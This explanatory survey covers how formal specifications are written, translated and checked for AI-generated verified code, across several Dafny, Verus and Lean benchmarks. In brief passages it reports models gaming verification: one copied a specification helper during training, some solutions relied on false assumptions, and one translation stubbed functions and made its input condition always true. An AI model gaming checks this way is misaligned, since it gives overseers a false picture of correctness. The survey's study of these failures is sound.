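| Clover | Dafny | 60 | researchers | inspection by hand |
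| dafny-synthesis | Dafny | 153 | researchers (50), GPT-4 (103) | human grading of GPT-4's postconditions |
| *VERINA* | Lean | 189 | the benchmark's creators | tests |
| *CLEVER* | Lean | 161 | researchers | later audit by agents |
| AlgoVeri | Dafny, Verus, Lean | 77 in each | formal-methods experts | expert review, with extra Lean proofs for some hard tasks |
| Vericoding benchmark | Dafny, Verus, Lean | 12,504 in all | mostly models | compilation, comparison by a model, spot checks |

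### The vericoding benchmark

The last entry is far larger than the others because Bursuc and colleagues let models write most of it. It has 3,029 specifications in Dafny, 2,334 in Verus and 7,141 in Lean.

Bursuc and colleagues took some specifications from existing verification benchmarks, deleting the code and proofs. For APPS, one model wrote Dafny specifications from the Python problems and a second model judged the results. Other specifications came from the documentation of NumPy, a Python library for numerical work, and the team wrote the ones for arithmetic on very large numbers themselves. The biggest source, with 4,715 entries, was FVAPPS, an earlier dataset of model-written Lean specifications for APPS problems.

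For every source except FVAPPS, a model then translated the specifications into the other languages. The verifier for the target language checked each attempt, and the model used any error messages to try again. A model also compared each translation with its original, to catch tricks such as replacing a hard postcondition with `true`. After checks on compilation, formatting and quality, 10,868 specifications remained for the experiments. The other 1,636, including some that don't compile, are still in the public release for research on specification repair.

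The paper describes 6,174 of the specifications as new, unseen problems. That number counts translations separately, so an exercise translated from Python into all three languages counts three times. The 10,868 specifications cover about 6,400 different exercises, if we count only the language with the most surviving versions for each source. Of those exercises, 4,006 are from FVAPPS. Even the 6,400 figure overstates the variety, because the 62 large-number tasks are combinations of 13 functions.

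To judge quality, the researchers inspected five randomly chosen successful solutions for each language and source, about 120 in all. About 9% had a specification that was too weak, and another 15% had a poorly translated one. The first figure probably overstates the share of weak specifications in the whole benchmark, because weak specifications are easier to satisfy and so more likely to appear among the successes. But the share among successes is the relevant one for interpreting the benchmark's scores.

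Translating specifications from one language to another made some faults worse. One contest problem supplies its input as lines of text, and its Dafny specification used functions for splitting the text without defining what they do. The model that translated the specification into Verus filled the gaps with functions that return the word "dummy" for any text, and made the condition for valid input always true. Automatic checks found related problems in tasks that stayed in the experiments. In Lean, 49 of the 62 large-number tasks rely on a definition left blank. In Verus, 150 of the 440 tasks from DafnyBench have problems with types that exist only for specifications.

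Tan later had Claude Opus 4.5 score the benchmark's 2,334 usable Dafny tasks for how well the specification matched the description, how much of the solution it revealed, and how difficult the task was. Only 1,149 tasks passed. The filter also removed easy tasks, and nobody reports checking the model's scores by hand, so the share that failed isn't a defect rate. Tasks from DafnyBench passed much more often (66%) than those from APPS (29%), where models had written the specifications.

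### Specifications that repeat the implementation

Translated specifications commonly have the defect of restating the solution. A person or model translating an exercise usually has the solution at hand, and the easiest exact specification to write is that the output equals whatever the solution computes. In one example from the vericoding benchmark, shortened here and with names changed, the task is to count the multiples of k between a and b.

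```dafny
function FloorDiv(n: int, d: int): int
  requires d > 0
{ if n >= 0 then n / d else (n - d + 1) / d }

method CountMultiples(k: int, a: int, b: int) returns (count: int)
  requires k > 0 && a <= b
  ensures count == FloorDiv(b, k) - FloorDiv(a - 1, k)
```

The only insight needed to solve this exercise efficiently is the subtraction in the last line. A model can copy that line into the body of the method, and Dafny will accept it. A specification that describes the answer without giving the method would be:

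```dafny
  ensures count == |set x: int | a <= x <= b && x % k == 0|
```

This means that `count` is the size of the set of numbers from a to b that are divisible by k. A model would have to find the subtraction and then prove that it gives this size.

The first version also contains a bug, which shows why the defect matters beyond benchmark scores. Its special case for negative numbers is correct in languages whose integer division rounds towards zero, but Dafny rounds down when the divisor is positive, so the special case sometimes subtracts one too many. There is one even number from -1 to 0, but for k = 2 this specification requires the answer 2. A correct program therefore fails verification, while code that repeats the formula passes and gives a wrong answer, because the proof establishes only that the code agrees with the specification.

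Models take advantage of such specifications. Tan describes a task about the remaining area of a farm, where a helper function in the specification computes the area. During training, a model simply called the helper and returned its result.

A specification can contain a computation without being defective. One problem in the vericoding benchmark is to add two binary numbers stored as strings of digits. Its specification defines a function that converts a string to an ordinary number, and requires the converted result to equal the sum of the converted inputs. The specification doesn't include the rule for carrying digits, so the code still has to supply the algorithm. For very simple exercises, the specification and the code may unavoidably overlap. For example, any exact specification of a function that multiplies two numbers will contain the multiplication.

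Bursuc and colleagues reduced the problem by making some helpers "ghost" functions, which specifications can use but running code can't call. A model can still copy the text of a ghost function, though. *CLEVER* went further and used specifications that Lean cannot evaluate. For a sequence similar to the Fibonacci numbers, its specification gives rules that determine the value at each position, and the model has to work out how to compute it. But nobody can run such a specification on an example to check it, which may be partly why some of CLEVER's errors remained.

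### Why the rates for the three languages don't compare

In the success rates given earlier (82% in Dafny, 44% in Verus and 27% in Lean), a task counts as solved if any of nine models solved it, usually within five tries. The highest rates for a single model were 67.5% in Dafny (Claude Opus 4.1), 30.9% in Verus and 17.9% in Lean (both GPT-5).

Only part of the difference between these rates comes from the languages themselves. Dafny's solver finds many proofs that a Lean user has to write out. Verus code uses fixed-size numbers, so the model must also prove that no calculation overflows.

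But the tasks differ too. A quarter of the Lean tasks behind the 27% came from one NumPy source, whose specifications used a Lean feature that was then very new. The models together solved only 7.6% of those tasks, and without them the Lean rate would be about 33%. In Verus, the rate ranged from 4.8% on arithmetic with large numbers to 77.9% on a set of programs that people had originally specified in Verus. A faulty translation can also make the same exercise trivial in one language and impossible in another. The Lean figure also leaves out FVAPPS, where GPT-5 alone solved 38% because the specifications are weaker.

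Zhao and colleagues removed most of these differences by giving each problem the same specification in all three languages. Gemini 3 Flash solved 40% in Dafny, 25% in Verus and 8% in Lean. GPT-5.3 Codex, with fewer rounds of repair, solved 43%, 12% and 12%. Dafny still led with both models, but Verus beat Lean only with Gemini. Lean may still be at some disadvantage, because the shared specifications aren't always written in the way that suits it best.

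Scores were also lower overall. GPT-5.3 Codex is newer than any model in the vericoding study, but its 43% in Dafny is far below the 67.5% that Claude Opus 4.1 scored in that study. The most likely reason is that textbook algorithms are much harder than the short exercises that make up the vericoding benchmark.

All these rates go out of date quickly. The vericoding benchmark includes the 161 CLEVER specifications, and in September 2025 the nine models together solved 8.1% of them. In May 2026, Sosso and colleagues reported that GPT-5.4 alone produced proven code for 105 of the 161, or 65%. It worked as an agent with search tools and more time, so the model accounts for only part of the increase. Still, the 27% rate for Lean no longer describes current models.

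### What a high score shows

A high score on these benchmarks shows that a model can find code and a proof for a given specification, but the program may still not do what the exercise asked if the specification is faulty. In the audit of CLEVER, Claude Opus 4.6 produced proven code for 104 of the 161 tasks, but the specification or a definition it used was faulty in 34 of those, about a third. The proportion was similar for GPT-5.4, at 33 of 105.

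The same faults also made the models look worse than they were. On the 78 tasks that the audit found sound, Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded on 90% and GPT-5.4 on 92%. Many of the remaining tasks are impossible, or possible only by accident. Of the 80 faulty references, 48 had mistakes in writing Lean rather than in understanding the exercise. The most common mistake was writing "P and Q" instead of "if P then Q". For an exercise that says to halve a number if it is even, this gives "the number is even and the result is half of it", which is false for every odd number, so no program can satisfy the specification for every input. Another 21 references were based on a misreading of the description.

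While trying to prove code correct, the agents noticed only about half of the faulty reference specifications. They missed the rest largely because they could still write code that satisfied them. Comparing each reference with a second specification, written independently from the same description, exposed far more faults. A dataset can therefore contain many faulty specifications even if every one comes with a verified program.

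These specifications also leave out some requirements. In Dafny, 56% of Gemini 3 Flash's solutions to the AlgoVeri problems passed the verifier, but only 40% also passed a second check by a model. The solutions that passed only the verifier either relied on a cheat, such as a false assumption, or used a simpler algorithm than the one requested. The simpler programs return correct outputs, and they pass the verifier because the specification doesn't mention the algorithm or its running time, which may matter a great deal to a user.

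The choice of exercises also limits how far a score applies to ordinary software. Misu and colleagues removed exercises that needed Python libraries, and Sun and colleagues avoided programs with more than one method. Most tasks in the vericoding benchmark ask for a single function, and solutions typically take fewer than 100 lines. These choices make specifications easier to write and check, but they exclude most code that calls a database, keeps data between requests or depends on another team's service. Translating more exercises will produce more specifications of sorting, counting and searching, but very few that a team writing the excluded code could use.

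## Having a model write the specification from a plain description

In specification autoformalization, a model turns a plain description of a program into a specification. This is the direct remedy for someone who has a description of their own program, since a translated exercise doesn't help them. Several studies from 2026 measured how well autoformalization works, and their best results range from 16% to 98%, mostly because they measured different things.

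### The procedure on one example

Agarwal and colleagues gave their models a workflow that a person could follow equally well. The model reads the description, lists what the inputs are guaranteed to satisfy and what the outputs must satisfy, writes each list as a predicate (a function that returns true or false), runs the tool, and revises.

One of their tasks, problem 1051B from the programming-contest site Codeforces, gives two numbers l and r. The program must split all the whole numbers from l to r into pairs, so that the two numbers in each pair have no common factor above 1. The description promises that r is at most 10^18, that there are at most 300,000 numbers, and that r - l is odd, so nothing is left over. In Dafny, a faithful specification could look like this:

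```dafny
predicate Divides(d: int, n: int)
  requires d > 0
{ n % d == 0 }

predicate Appears(n: int, pairs: seq<(int, int)>)
{ exists i :: 0 <= i < |pairs| && (pairs[i].0 == n || pairs[i].1 == n) }

ghost predicate ValidInput(l: int, r: int)
{
  1 <= l < r <= 1_000_000_000_000_000_000 &&
  r - l < 300_000 && (r - l) % 2 == 1
}

ghost predicate ValidOutput(l: int, r: int, pairs: seq<(int, int)>)
{
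  |pairs| == (r - l + 1) / 2 &&
  (forall n :: l <= n <= r ==> Appears(n, pairs)) &&
  (forall i, d :: 0 <= i < |pairs| && d > 1 && Divides(d, pairs[i].0)
    ==> !Divides(d, pairs[i].1))
}
```

The first two conditions in `ValidOutput` put every number in exactly one pair, since there are as many places as numbers. The last condition requires that no d above 1 divides both numbers in a pair. The problem lets a program answer "NO" if no valid pairing exists. But pairing neighbors always works, so "NO" is never correct and the specification can leave it out.

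Running the verifier at this point finds little besides syntax errors because there is no program to check yet, so the writer needs examples to test the specification. For the numbers 3 to 6, the pairing (3, 4), (5, 6) must pass, and the pairing (4, 5), (3, 6) must fail because 3 divides both 3 and 6.

### Verus-SpecGym: testing specifications by running them

In May 2026, Agarwal and colleagues turned this procedure into a benchmark, Verus-SpecBench, with 581 Codeforces problems. The models worked as agents in an environment called Verus-SpecGym, where they could edit files, run Verus and read its documentation. Each agent could spend up to $2.50 and 75 minutes per problem. The benchmark fixed the data types in advance, so the agents only had to write the two predicates and any helpers.

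Verus specifications are logical statements and don't normally run. The evaluator first uses Verus to try to prove that the specification accepts a given test case, or that it rejects it. If neither proof succeeds, the evaluator compiles the predicates into ordinary Rust and runs them. A `forall` becomes a loop, so it needs explicit limits (the condition on d above would need an upper limit). The evaluator can therefore test a specification without an expert's reference specification and without having a model judge it.

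Each problem comes with four groups of test cases:

- valid inputs, which the precondition must accept (80 per problem on average)
- invalid inputs, which it must reject (21)
- correct outputs, which the postcondition must accept (78)
- wrong outputs, which it must reject (55)

Official contest tests contain only valid inputs and correct outputs, so most of the cases that a specification should reject come from "hacks". On Codeforces, once a program has passed the official tests, another competitor can submit an input designed to break it. If the site rejects that input, the benchmark uses it as an invalid input. Otherwise, the benchmark uses the attacked program's output as a correct or wrong output, depending on the site's verdict. Hacks make good hard cases because people wrote them to exploit mistakes in real programs that had looked right.

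A specification succeeds only if it handles every case correctly. The right-hand column below shows how the models would have scored without the cases that a specification must reject.

| Model | All four groups | Only the groups to accept |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 77.8% | 82.4% |
| GPT-5.3 Codex | 57.8% | 76.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 51.1% | 58.7% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 25.5% | 29.1% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 24.3% | 31.8% |
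| GLM-5.1 | 21.5% | 24.8% |

GPT-5.3 Codex loses 19 points to specifications that accept everything they should but also something they shouldn't. This mistake was hard to notice because the three sample cases agents could test their drafts on were all ones a specification should accept, so even a predicate that is always true would have passed. It would help to give the model some wrong outputs to test against as well.

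The low scores of the last three models, which have open weights, partly reflect unfamiliarity with Verus, because many of their specifications didn't compile. Compilation errors also account for 54 of GPT-5.3 Codex's 245 failures. Harder problems were harder to specify. Gemini, the best model, succeeded on 90% of the easiest group and 50% of the hardest.

Results on individual problems also varied widely between attempts. GPT-5.3 Codex scored between 56% and 58% in each of three full runs, but it solved 75.6% of the problems at least once and only 34.8% all three times. Asking several times therefore helps a lot if the user can recognize the right answer.

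### What the wrong specifications looked like

GPT-5.3 Codex wrote a specification for the pairing problem that accepted a wrong output. It required only that the two numbers in a pair not both be even. That condition is necessary, but it also allows (3, 6), so a verifier could certify a program that returns this wrong pair. The model made a similar mistake on problem 1027C, which asks for four sticks that form a rectangle with the smallest possible ratio of squared perimeter to area. It wrote a helper function to compare two rectangles by this ratio but never used it, so its specification accepted rectangles that didn't have the smallest ratio.

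In problem 1028C, the input is a list of n rectangles, and the program must find a point that lies in at least n - 1 of them. The problem description guarantees that such a point exists. GPT-5.3 Codex and Gemini both wrote preconditions that check the coordinates of each rectangle but omit this guarantee, so they accept three rectangles stacked with gaps between them. No point lies in two of those rectangles, so no program can return a correct answer, and the specification is over-strong.

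Gemini's specification for problem 2074D rejected valid outputs. The problem asks how many points with whole-number coordinates lie inside at least one of several circles centered on the x-axis. The specification listed horizontal intervals, sorted them, merged the overlaps and added up the lengths. An error somewhere in these steps made it reject 13, the correct answer for a circle of radius 2 centered at 0 and one of radius 1 centered at 1. Claude Opus 4.6 solved the same problem more simply, by using the tallest circle at each x to determine how many points to count. This version is also much easier for a person to check.

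### Asking a model to judge the specification

It takes less work to show a model the description and the specification and ask whether they match. Agarwal and colleagues tried this with GPT-5.3 Codex on its own specifications, leaving out those that didn't compile. The model accepted 49 of the 191 that the tests had shown to be wrong, or 26%. It also rejected 26 of the 336 that passed every test. Some of those rejections may have been right, because a finite set of tests can miss errors.

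Later judges have done better on easier material. *claimcheck* (Amster, Baker and colleagues, 2026) splits the job between two models. One translates the specification into English without seeing the original description, and the other compares the two English texts. On Dafny specifications of textbook programs, this caught 94.5% of the faulty ones and accepted about 92% of the faithful ones. A single call to the judging model, with the same list of typical mismatches and harmless rewrites, caught nearly as many faults (92.3%) but raised more false alarms. The gain from splitting the job shrank with stronger judges. The faults were deliberate edits to short programs, which are probably easier to spot than the mistakes models make on contest problems, so the 5.5% miss rate doesn't replace the 26%.

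### Why a Dafny study reports 98%

Faria, Trigo and colleagues reported a far higher success rate in *Automatic Generation of Formal Specification and Verification Annotations Using LLMs* (January 2026). Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2, running in parallel, produced specifications and hints that Dafny accepted for 98.2% of 110 programs.

The models received much more than a description. They had the finished code, comments saying what it should do, and test methods with assertions about the results. Dafny checks these assertions without running the code, using only the specification of the method that the test calls. So if the postcondition allows a search for a missing number to return either -1 or -2, Dafny can't prove a test's assertion that it returns -1.

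One of the programs searches an array for a value and returns any position where it occurs. In one attempt, Claude Opus 4.5 wrote a postcondition that allowed results below -1. Dafny accepted the method, but the tests failed and exposed the weakness. In another attempt, the model required the position of the first occurrence. The description doesn't ask for that, but the code happens to return it, so everything passed. To catch such cases, the researchers added assertions that Dafny should be unable to prove, for example that searching for 3 in [3, 2, 1, 3] returns 0. If Dafny can prove one, the specification requires more than the description does.

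The difference between 98.2% and 77.8% has several causes:

- **The tasks.** Of the 110 programs, 85 are revised versions of dafny-synthesis programs, which come from beginners' exercises. The Codeforces problems are harder on average.
- **The material supplied.** Working code settles many questions that a description leaves open, such as what to do with an empty array.
- **The number of attempts.** The two models had up to ten rounds, with Dafny's error messages after each failure, and they needed eight to reach 98.2%. Their first attempts succeeded for 47.3% of the programs.
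- **The meaning of success.** In the Dafny study, a program counted as solved if the verifier accepted the code and the visible tests. Verus-SpecBench used a couple of hundred test cases per problem, nearly all of them hidden from the model.

The Dafny study was harder in one respect, because the models' proofs also had to pass the verifier. The models failed on only two programs, whose human solutions needed 4 and 10 lemmas. Faria and colleagues examined 165 failed attempts by Claude Opus 4.5, and only 7 had code that verified but a postcondition too weak for the tests.

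They also compared the generated specifications with expert ones by hand and found 106 of the 110, or 96.4%, logically equivalent. This figure is more comparable to the Verus-SpecBench results because it measures the specification, not the proof. Of the other four, one had the over-strong postcondition above and three omitted an input restriction given in the description. Claude Opus 4.5 produced correct versions of all four after the researchers added assertions that should fail. Gemini's 90% on the easiest Codeforces problems is close to 96.4%, so easier tasks probably account for much of the difference. A team with a description but no code or tests should still expect results closer to those on Verus-SpecBench.

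### Tracing each clause to a requirement

When a long specification fails a test, it may be unclear which part is wrong, and a model that rewrites the whole thing can break parts that were right. Ye, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Intent-aligned Formal Specification Synthesis via Traceable Refinement*, address this with VeriSpecGen, a system for writing specifications in Lean. It works as follows:

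1. A model breaks the description into small requirements, each of which examples can test. For "find the most frequent element", these are that the list isn't empty, that no element occurs more often than the answer, and that a tie-breaking rule applies.
2. It writes test cases for each requirement, including invalid inputs and wrong outputs, and records which requirement each case tests.
3. It writes the specification, ideally with a separate clause for each requirement.
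4. Lean tries to prove that the specification handles each case correctly. If Lean can't decide, a model judges that case.
5. If a case fails, the record shows which requirement it belongs to, and the model repairs that clause and leaves the others alone.
6. Once everything passes, the model tries to invent new cases that break the specification. Any that succeed join the test set, and the repairs continue.

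In the example, the tie-breaking rule makes 2 the right answer for the list [1, 2], but the first draft also accepted other answers. The failed test pointed to the tie-breaking requirement, so the model had to change only one clause.

VeriSpecGen raised Claude Opus 4.5's score on the specification tasks in *VERINA* from 59.0% to 86.6%. The largest gain was 31.8 points, for Qwen3-Coder-480B, and the smallest was 7.2 points, for a model with 4 billion parameters. Part of the gain comes from extra attempts, because the 59.0% is from single attempts while VeriSpecGen could revise up to 25 times. Ye and colleagues measured how much by removing parts of the system.

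| Method | Claude Opus 4.5 | Qwen3-Coder-30B |
|---|---|---|
| One attempt | 59.0% | 29.3% |
| Revising by the model's own judgment | 72.2% | 27.0% |
| Revising with tests, but without separate requirements | 73.8% | 20.9% |
| VeriSpecGen without the attempts to break the result | 81.0% | 48.9% |
| Full VeriSpecGen | 86.6% | 50.3% |

Just letting Claude Opus 4.5 revise its own work gave about half of the gain. Adding tests without tracing them to requirements gave little more, and made the smaller model worse than a single attempt. The breakdown into requirements and the targeted repairs therefore seem to matter most, although the experiment didn't test them separately.

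The expected outputs for the tests came from a program that a model had written from the same description. If that program rests on a misreading, the tests will contain the misreading too, and the specification can pass all of them. A user who knows a few correct answers should compare them with the generated tests. (The researchers also used the records of these repairs to train smaller models.)

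### Python functions and real repositories

Most models are unfamiliar with Verus and Lean, which could explain many of the errors. *CodeSpecBench* (Chen, Dai and colleagues, 2026) avoids this problem by asking for preconditions and postconditions as ordinary Python functions. Its first set has 2,494 self-contained problems from LeetCode, a site for practicing coding questions. Each problem comes with about 100 cases that the specification should accept and 118 that it should reject, and the wrong outputs come from faulty model-written programs. GPT-5-mini had the best result, 47.0%.

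Python may have made one part of the task harder. About a quarter of GPT-5-mini's failed test cases, and nearly a third of another model's, involved input types. In Dafny or Verus, the function signature would rule out many of those inputs before the precondition applied. But the more serious fault, as in Verus, was that the specifications were too weak. Gemini 2.5 Pro's specifications accepted all the correct cases for 88% of the problems but rejected all the wrong ones for only 53%, so unfamiliar syntax does not fully explain the weakness.

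The second set has 500 real bug reports and feature requests from large open-source Python projects. The model receives the report, the relevant code and the signatures of the functions that the fix changed, and writes conditions for those functions. The conditions must accept the repaired version's behavior and reject the faulty version's. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did best, with 20.2%. Here the specifications were more often too strict than too loose. Claude's specifications accepted all the valid behavior for 37% of the tasks and rejected the faulty behavior for 57%. Common causes of failure were conditions that failed to resolve the project's own dependencies or fitted only one implementation.

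Specifying whole systems is also hard. In *TLA+-Bench*, Bisharat, Nazari and colleagues (2026) tested models on TLA+, a language for specifying systems with many interacting parts. The best model wrote a correct specification 16% of the time. This rose to 26% when the model was also given the names that the checking tool expected, so some of the failures were only due to mismatched names.

### When the same model goes on to write the code

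*Self-Spec Verifiable Code Generation*, from September 2026, covers the whole process, from writing the specification to producing verified code, with a benchmark called VeriCodeBench. It has 400 problems, 100 each in C, Java, Rust and Python, and the Rust problems use Verus. Full success requires code that the verifier accepts and a specification that covers every item on a hidden, human-written list of requirements. An automatic procedure checks this coverage by logical implication.

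Claude Sonnet 5 was the strongest model. With no repairs, it produced verified code for 338 of the 400 problems, but only 239 of those programs had specifications that covered every requirement. The other 29% or so failed the coverage check. In Verus, the verifier accepted 96 of 100 programs, but only 68 were full successes, so a verification rate can overstate success when the model also writes the specifications. The true share of incomplete specifications may be somewhat lower, because the check gives no credit for clauses it can't parse.

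*Self-Spec Verifiable Code Generation* also introduces CodeNova, which lists the constraints in the description before writing the specification, then uses the verifier's messages to repair the code. It raised Claude Sonnet 5's full successes from 239 to 262, a success rate of 65.5%. The repairs don't change the specification, so they can't restore a requirement it left out.

More complete specifications sometimes led to less verified code. When Kimi K2.7 Code listed the constraints first, its average coverage in Verus rose from 70% to 76%, but the number of verified programs fell from 91 to 60. Completeness alone doesn't seem to explain the drop, because the same model, with verifier-guided repairs, verified 93 of 100 programs when it received the curated specifications, which cover everything. Its own longer specifications were probably also needlessly complicated or too strong.

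### Why a model can write the code but not the specification

GPT-5.3 Codex wrote a wrong specification for 187 Verus-SpecBench problems on which Agarwal and colleagues could also test its code. It solved 153 of them, or 82%, in Python. Every input in these problems has exactly one correct output, so a correct program, rewritten as a mathematical function, would have been an exact postcondition. The model therefore often knew how to determine the right answer. (Some of the failures were only Verus syntax errors, which writing in Python avoids.)

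Part of the explanation is that code can leave some conditions implicit. Dai, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Validating Autoformalized Specifications via Contrapuntal Languages*, give the example of finding the last position in a list where a number is smaller than the one before it, or returning -1 if there is none. A program can search from the end and return -1 after the loop. It reaches that line only if the search has found nothing, so it doesn't need to state the condition. A specification has no order of execution, so it must state the condition explicitly. The most common wrong specification from the model Qwen3.6-Flash required only that the result be either the right position or -1, so a program that always returns -1 would satisfy it.

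The same explanation fits the Codeforces failures. A program that finds the best rectangle compares the candidates as it goes, but its specification must state that no other rectangle is better. The precondition must also include any guarantee about the input that the program relies on, even if the code never mentions it.

Models also repeat such mistakes, so voting among many attempts may not help. In 30 attempts at the example above, Qwen3.6-Flash wrote a specification with that wrong meaning 8 times and a correct one 5 times. Dai and colleagues instead had the model write each specification in two small languages, designed so that the same statement takes a different form in each. They accepted the result only if a solver proved the two versions equivalent. The share of accepted specifications that were correct was 12.0% higher than with the best alternative on one set of problems and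 42.9% higher on a harder one. Disagreement between the versions sometimes revealed that the description was ambiguous.

The published comparisons probably exaggerate how much better models are at writing code than specifications. In a separate comparison in *CodeSpecBench*, Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 77.2% on fixing issues in real repositories and 21.0% on writing specifications for them. The code scores come from the model developers' own reports, which used different set-ups. The tasks also differ, because a specification must reject many wrong outputs, while a program only has to produce right ones.

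The gap seems to be closing for self-contained problems with clear descriptions. Gemini's 77.8% and VeriSpecGen's 86.6% are high enough to make a model's first draft useful, and the newest models would probably do better on both benchmarks. But the gap had not disappeared by September 2026. Claude Sonnet 5 with CodeNova produced verified code for 391 of the 400 VeriCodeBench problems when given curated specifications, but fully succeeded on 262 when it had to write the specifications too. For code spread across a large repository, the best evidence is still the 20.2% from a 2025 model, which is a poor guide to how current models would do.

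## Deriving specifications from tests, reference programs and existing code

A team that wants to verify existing software may have no description good enough to formalize, but it does have the code, usually some tests, and sometimes an older version that people trust. The team can derive a specification from any of these instead of writing one from scratch. How useful the resulting proof is depends on how fully the source material reflects the intended behavior.

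### Turning fuzz tests into theorems

A fuzz test runs a library on huge numbers of random inputs and reports any that make it crash. Google's OSS-Fuzz project does this for many open-source libraries. Each test has an entry point, a short piece of code that passes a string of bytes to the library, for example as an image to decode. The implicit claim is that no string of bytes makes the library fail, but fuzzing checks only the inputs it tries.

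Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes a project with Theorem, a software verification company, to prove such claims for every input up to a size limit. The procedure was roughly as follows:

1. Compile the library and the entry point into one program for RISC-V, a processor architecture.
2. State in Rocq that this program exits normally on every allowed input, without a crash, a memory-safety error or a failed assertion.
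3. Have Claude write a proof, and have Rocq's kernel check it.
4. If there is a bug, have Claude patch the code and prove the patched version.

With b for the input, the specification in outline is:

$$\forall b.\; |b| < 64\ \text{MB} \implies \text{the program exits normally on } b$$

Claude produced no-crash proofs for 239 fuzz-test entry points in 123 libraries. The work took a few weeks, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026). The proofs total about 180 million lines, and a typical one has about 600,000, according to RBC-Ukraine's *Скрытые ошибки в ПО*. People have to read only the specification and the model of the processor and operating system that it relies on.

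The project also found hundreds of bugs, some of which had survived years of testing. In one decompressor, a counter could drop below zero and cause a write outside the allowed memory. An image decoder failed only on an input of about 64 MB with more than 2 GB of memory available, which is probably why fuzzing had missed it. Claude also found a vulnerability in libexpat, a popular XML parser, and a logic error that let a program bypass a restriction on loading files.

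The guarantee covers only the listed entry points, so a function that no fuzz test reaches may still crash. It assumes a single-threaded program with a fixed memory budget, running on a model of Linux, so it doesn't cover bugs that depend on the timing of several threads. Some of the proofs apply only to code that Claude had patched. Anthropic is publishing the proofs for targets that needed no changes, along with the specifications it couldn't prove and some of the trusted components, and has invited others to check them.

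Leip (2026), in *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification*, explains that proving things about a compiled program means users no longer have to trust the compiler. But such a proof applies only to that compiled program, and the proof here is for RISC-V. Most people run these libraries on other processors, such as x86, where a different compiler produces different instructions. The RISC-V proof is still good evidence about the x86 version, because a mistake in the source code would usually show up in both. Leip reports a first end-to-end proof for an x86 program running under Linux, and says that x86 is notably harder to model than RISC-V.

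### Why crashes are easier to specify than correct results

The same statement works for all 123 libraries because a crash is wrong whatever the library is for. Someone can say that an image decoder shouldn't write outside its own memory without understanding the image format. To specify correct results, they would have to define which picture each file encodes, and do the equivalent for every other library. Disagreements about intended behavior also matter much less. Galois couldn't find an agreed view of what PDF readers should do with malformed files, but everyone can agree that they shouldn't crash.

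The price is that the specification rules out very little. An image decoder that returned a blank picture for every file would satisfy it.

A fuzz test can specify more if it contains assertions. Suppose the entry point compresses its input, decompresses the result and asserts that the output matches the original input. A proof that the assertion never fails then establishes part of the library's functional correctness for all inputs, although a compressor that just copies its input would also pass. Adding assertions to fuzz tests is probably the easiest way for a team to get stronger proofs from this method, since a programmer can do it without learning Rocq.

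Ordinary unit tests are harder to use because a typical one gives only a single input and its expected output. Proving that the program handles that input adds nothing to running the test, so somebody has to generalize from the examples to a rule. Anthropic built an agent that does this for Python functions. It reads a function's signature, documentation and existing tests, infers properties that should always hold, and searches for inputs that break them. In a trial on over 100 popular packages, it found a real bug in `numpy.random.wald`, a random-number function, although the fix it proposed was wrong. The agent can find bugs this way because people wrote the documentation and tests to record what the function should do, which can differ from what the code does.

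### Translating a program and proving that nothing changed

A second program can also act as the specification. Theorem's *lf-lean* describes translating *Logical Foundations*, a textbook written in Rocq, into Lean. The book has 1,276 statements about functional programming, type theory and reasoning about programs. A tool called rocq-dove generated the specifications for all the translations using the Rocq source, so nobody wrote any by hand.

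For each statement, rocq-dove derives a theorem that any valid translation must satisfy. A model writes the Lean version, and another tool converts it back into Rocq so that both versions are in the same language. The model then proves that the original and converted versions are equivalent. A grader checks that the proof is valid, proves the required theorem and relies on no unsupported assumptions. If the check fails, the model revises the translation or the proof.

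The hard part was defining "equivalent". Plain equality is too strict, because Rocq treats two separately defined data types as different even if their definitions are identical. The usual replacement is *isomorphism*. Types A and B are isomorphic, written A ≅ B, if there are functions *to* : A → B and *from* : B → A that undo each other. A value a of type A corresponds to a value b of type B if to(a) = b.

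For propositions, isomorphism is far too loose. In Lean, all proofs of a proposition count as the same, so any true proposition is isomorphic to any other. The proposition `True` would pass as a translation of "my C++ compiler is correct", provided the compiler really was correct. Theorem therefore requires the parts to correspond as well. If a type has the form F(A, B), its translation must have the form F′(A′, B′), with A ≅ A′ and B ≅ B′, and F and F′ must also agree on all other corresponding arguments:

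$$(C \cong C') \to (D \cong D') \to \big(F(C, D) \cong F'(C', D')\big)$$

Theorem calls this *typewise isomorphism*. The method's main attraction is that a person has to review the definition only once, however many programs the tool is applied to. But a mistake in the definition would affect every translation. With plain isomorphism, all 1,276 specifications would have been open to the same trick.

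Models produced verified translations of 1,237 statements, or 97%, without help. Of the other 39, six were very difficult and blocked the remaining 33. People solved the six in about 15 hours, and models then finished the rest. Theorem estimates that the whole job would have taken people about 2.75 years, most of it spent on proofs. The equivalence proofs run to about 215,000 lines for 6,000 lines of Rocq source.

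Over 90% of the statements depend on earlier ones, and one depends on 61. Models never succeeded when they attempted more than nine dependencies at once, so Theorem gave them finished translations of everything a statement depended on and asked them to translate only the new part.

These proofs establish that the Lean statements mean the same as the Rocq ones, so any mistaken definition in the textbook would have to reappear in the translation. The task was also unusually convenient because the source was already in a language built for proofs. Translating C or COBOL this way would first require a precise mathematical definition of what programs in the source language do.

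### The new version must agree with the old one

The same idea works for any change that is supposed to leave a program's behavior alone, such as making it faster or reorganizing its code. With P for the precondition, the specification is:

$$\forall x.\; P(x) \implies \text{New}(x) = \text{Old}(x)$$

Here the specification repeats an implementation deliberately, although such repetition was a defect in the translated exercises. This makes sense when the old program is easier to trust than the new one, because it is simpler or because people have relied on it for years.

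FlashProve, a prototype for proving which language model generated a given reply, has a reference program of the simpler kind. Help Net Security's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (2026) describes its two programs for checking such proofs. The Lean program is slow but has a machine-checked guarantee about what it accepts, while the C++ program is for daily use. The two agreed on every test proof, but nobody has proved that they always agree, so the Lean program's guarantee doesn't extend to the C++ one. Comparing programs on many inputs like this is called *differential testing*. It takes much less work than proving equivalence and will often be a sensible first step.

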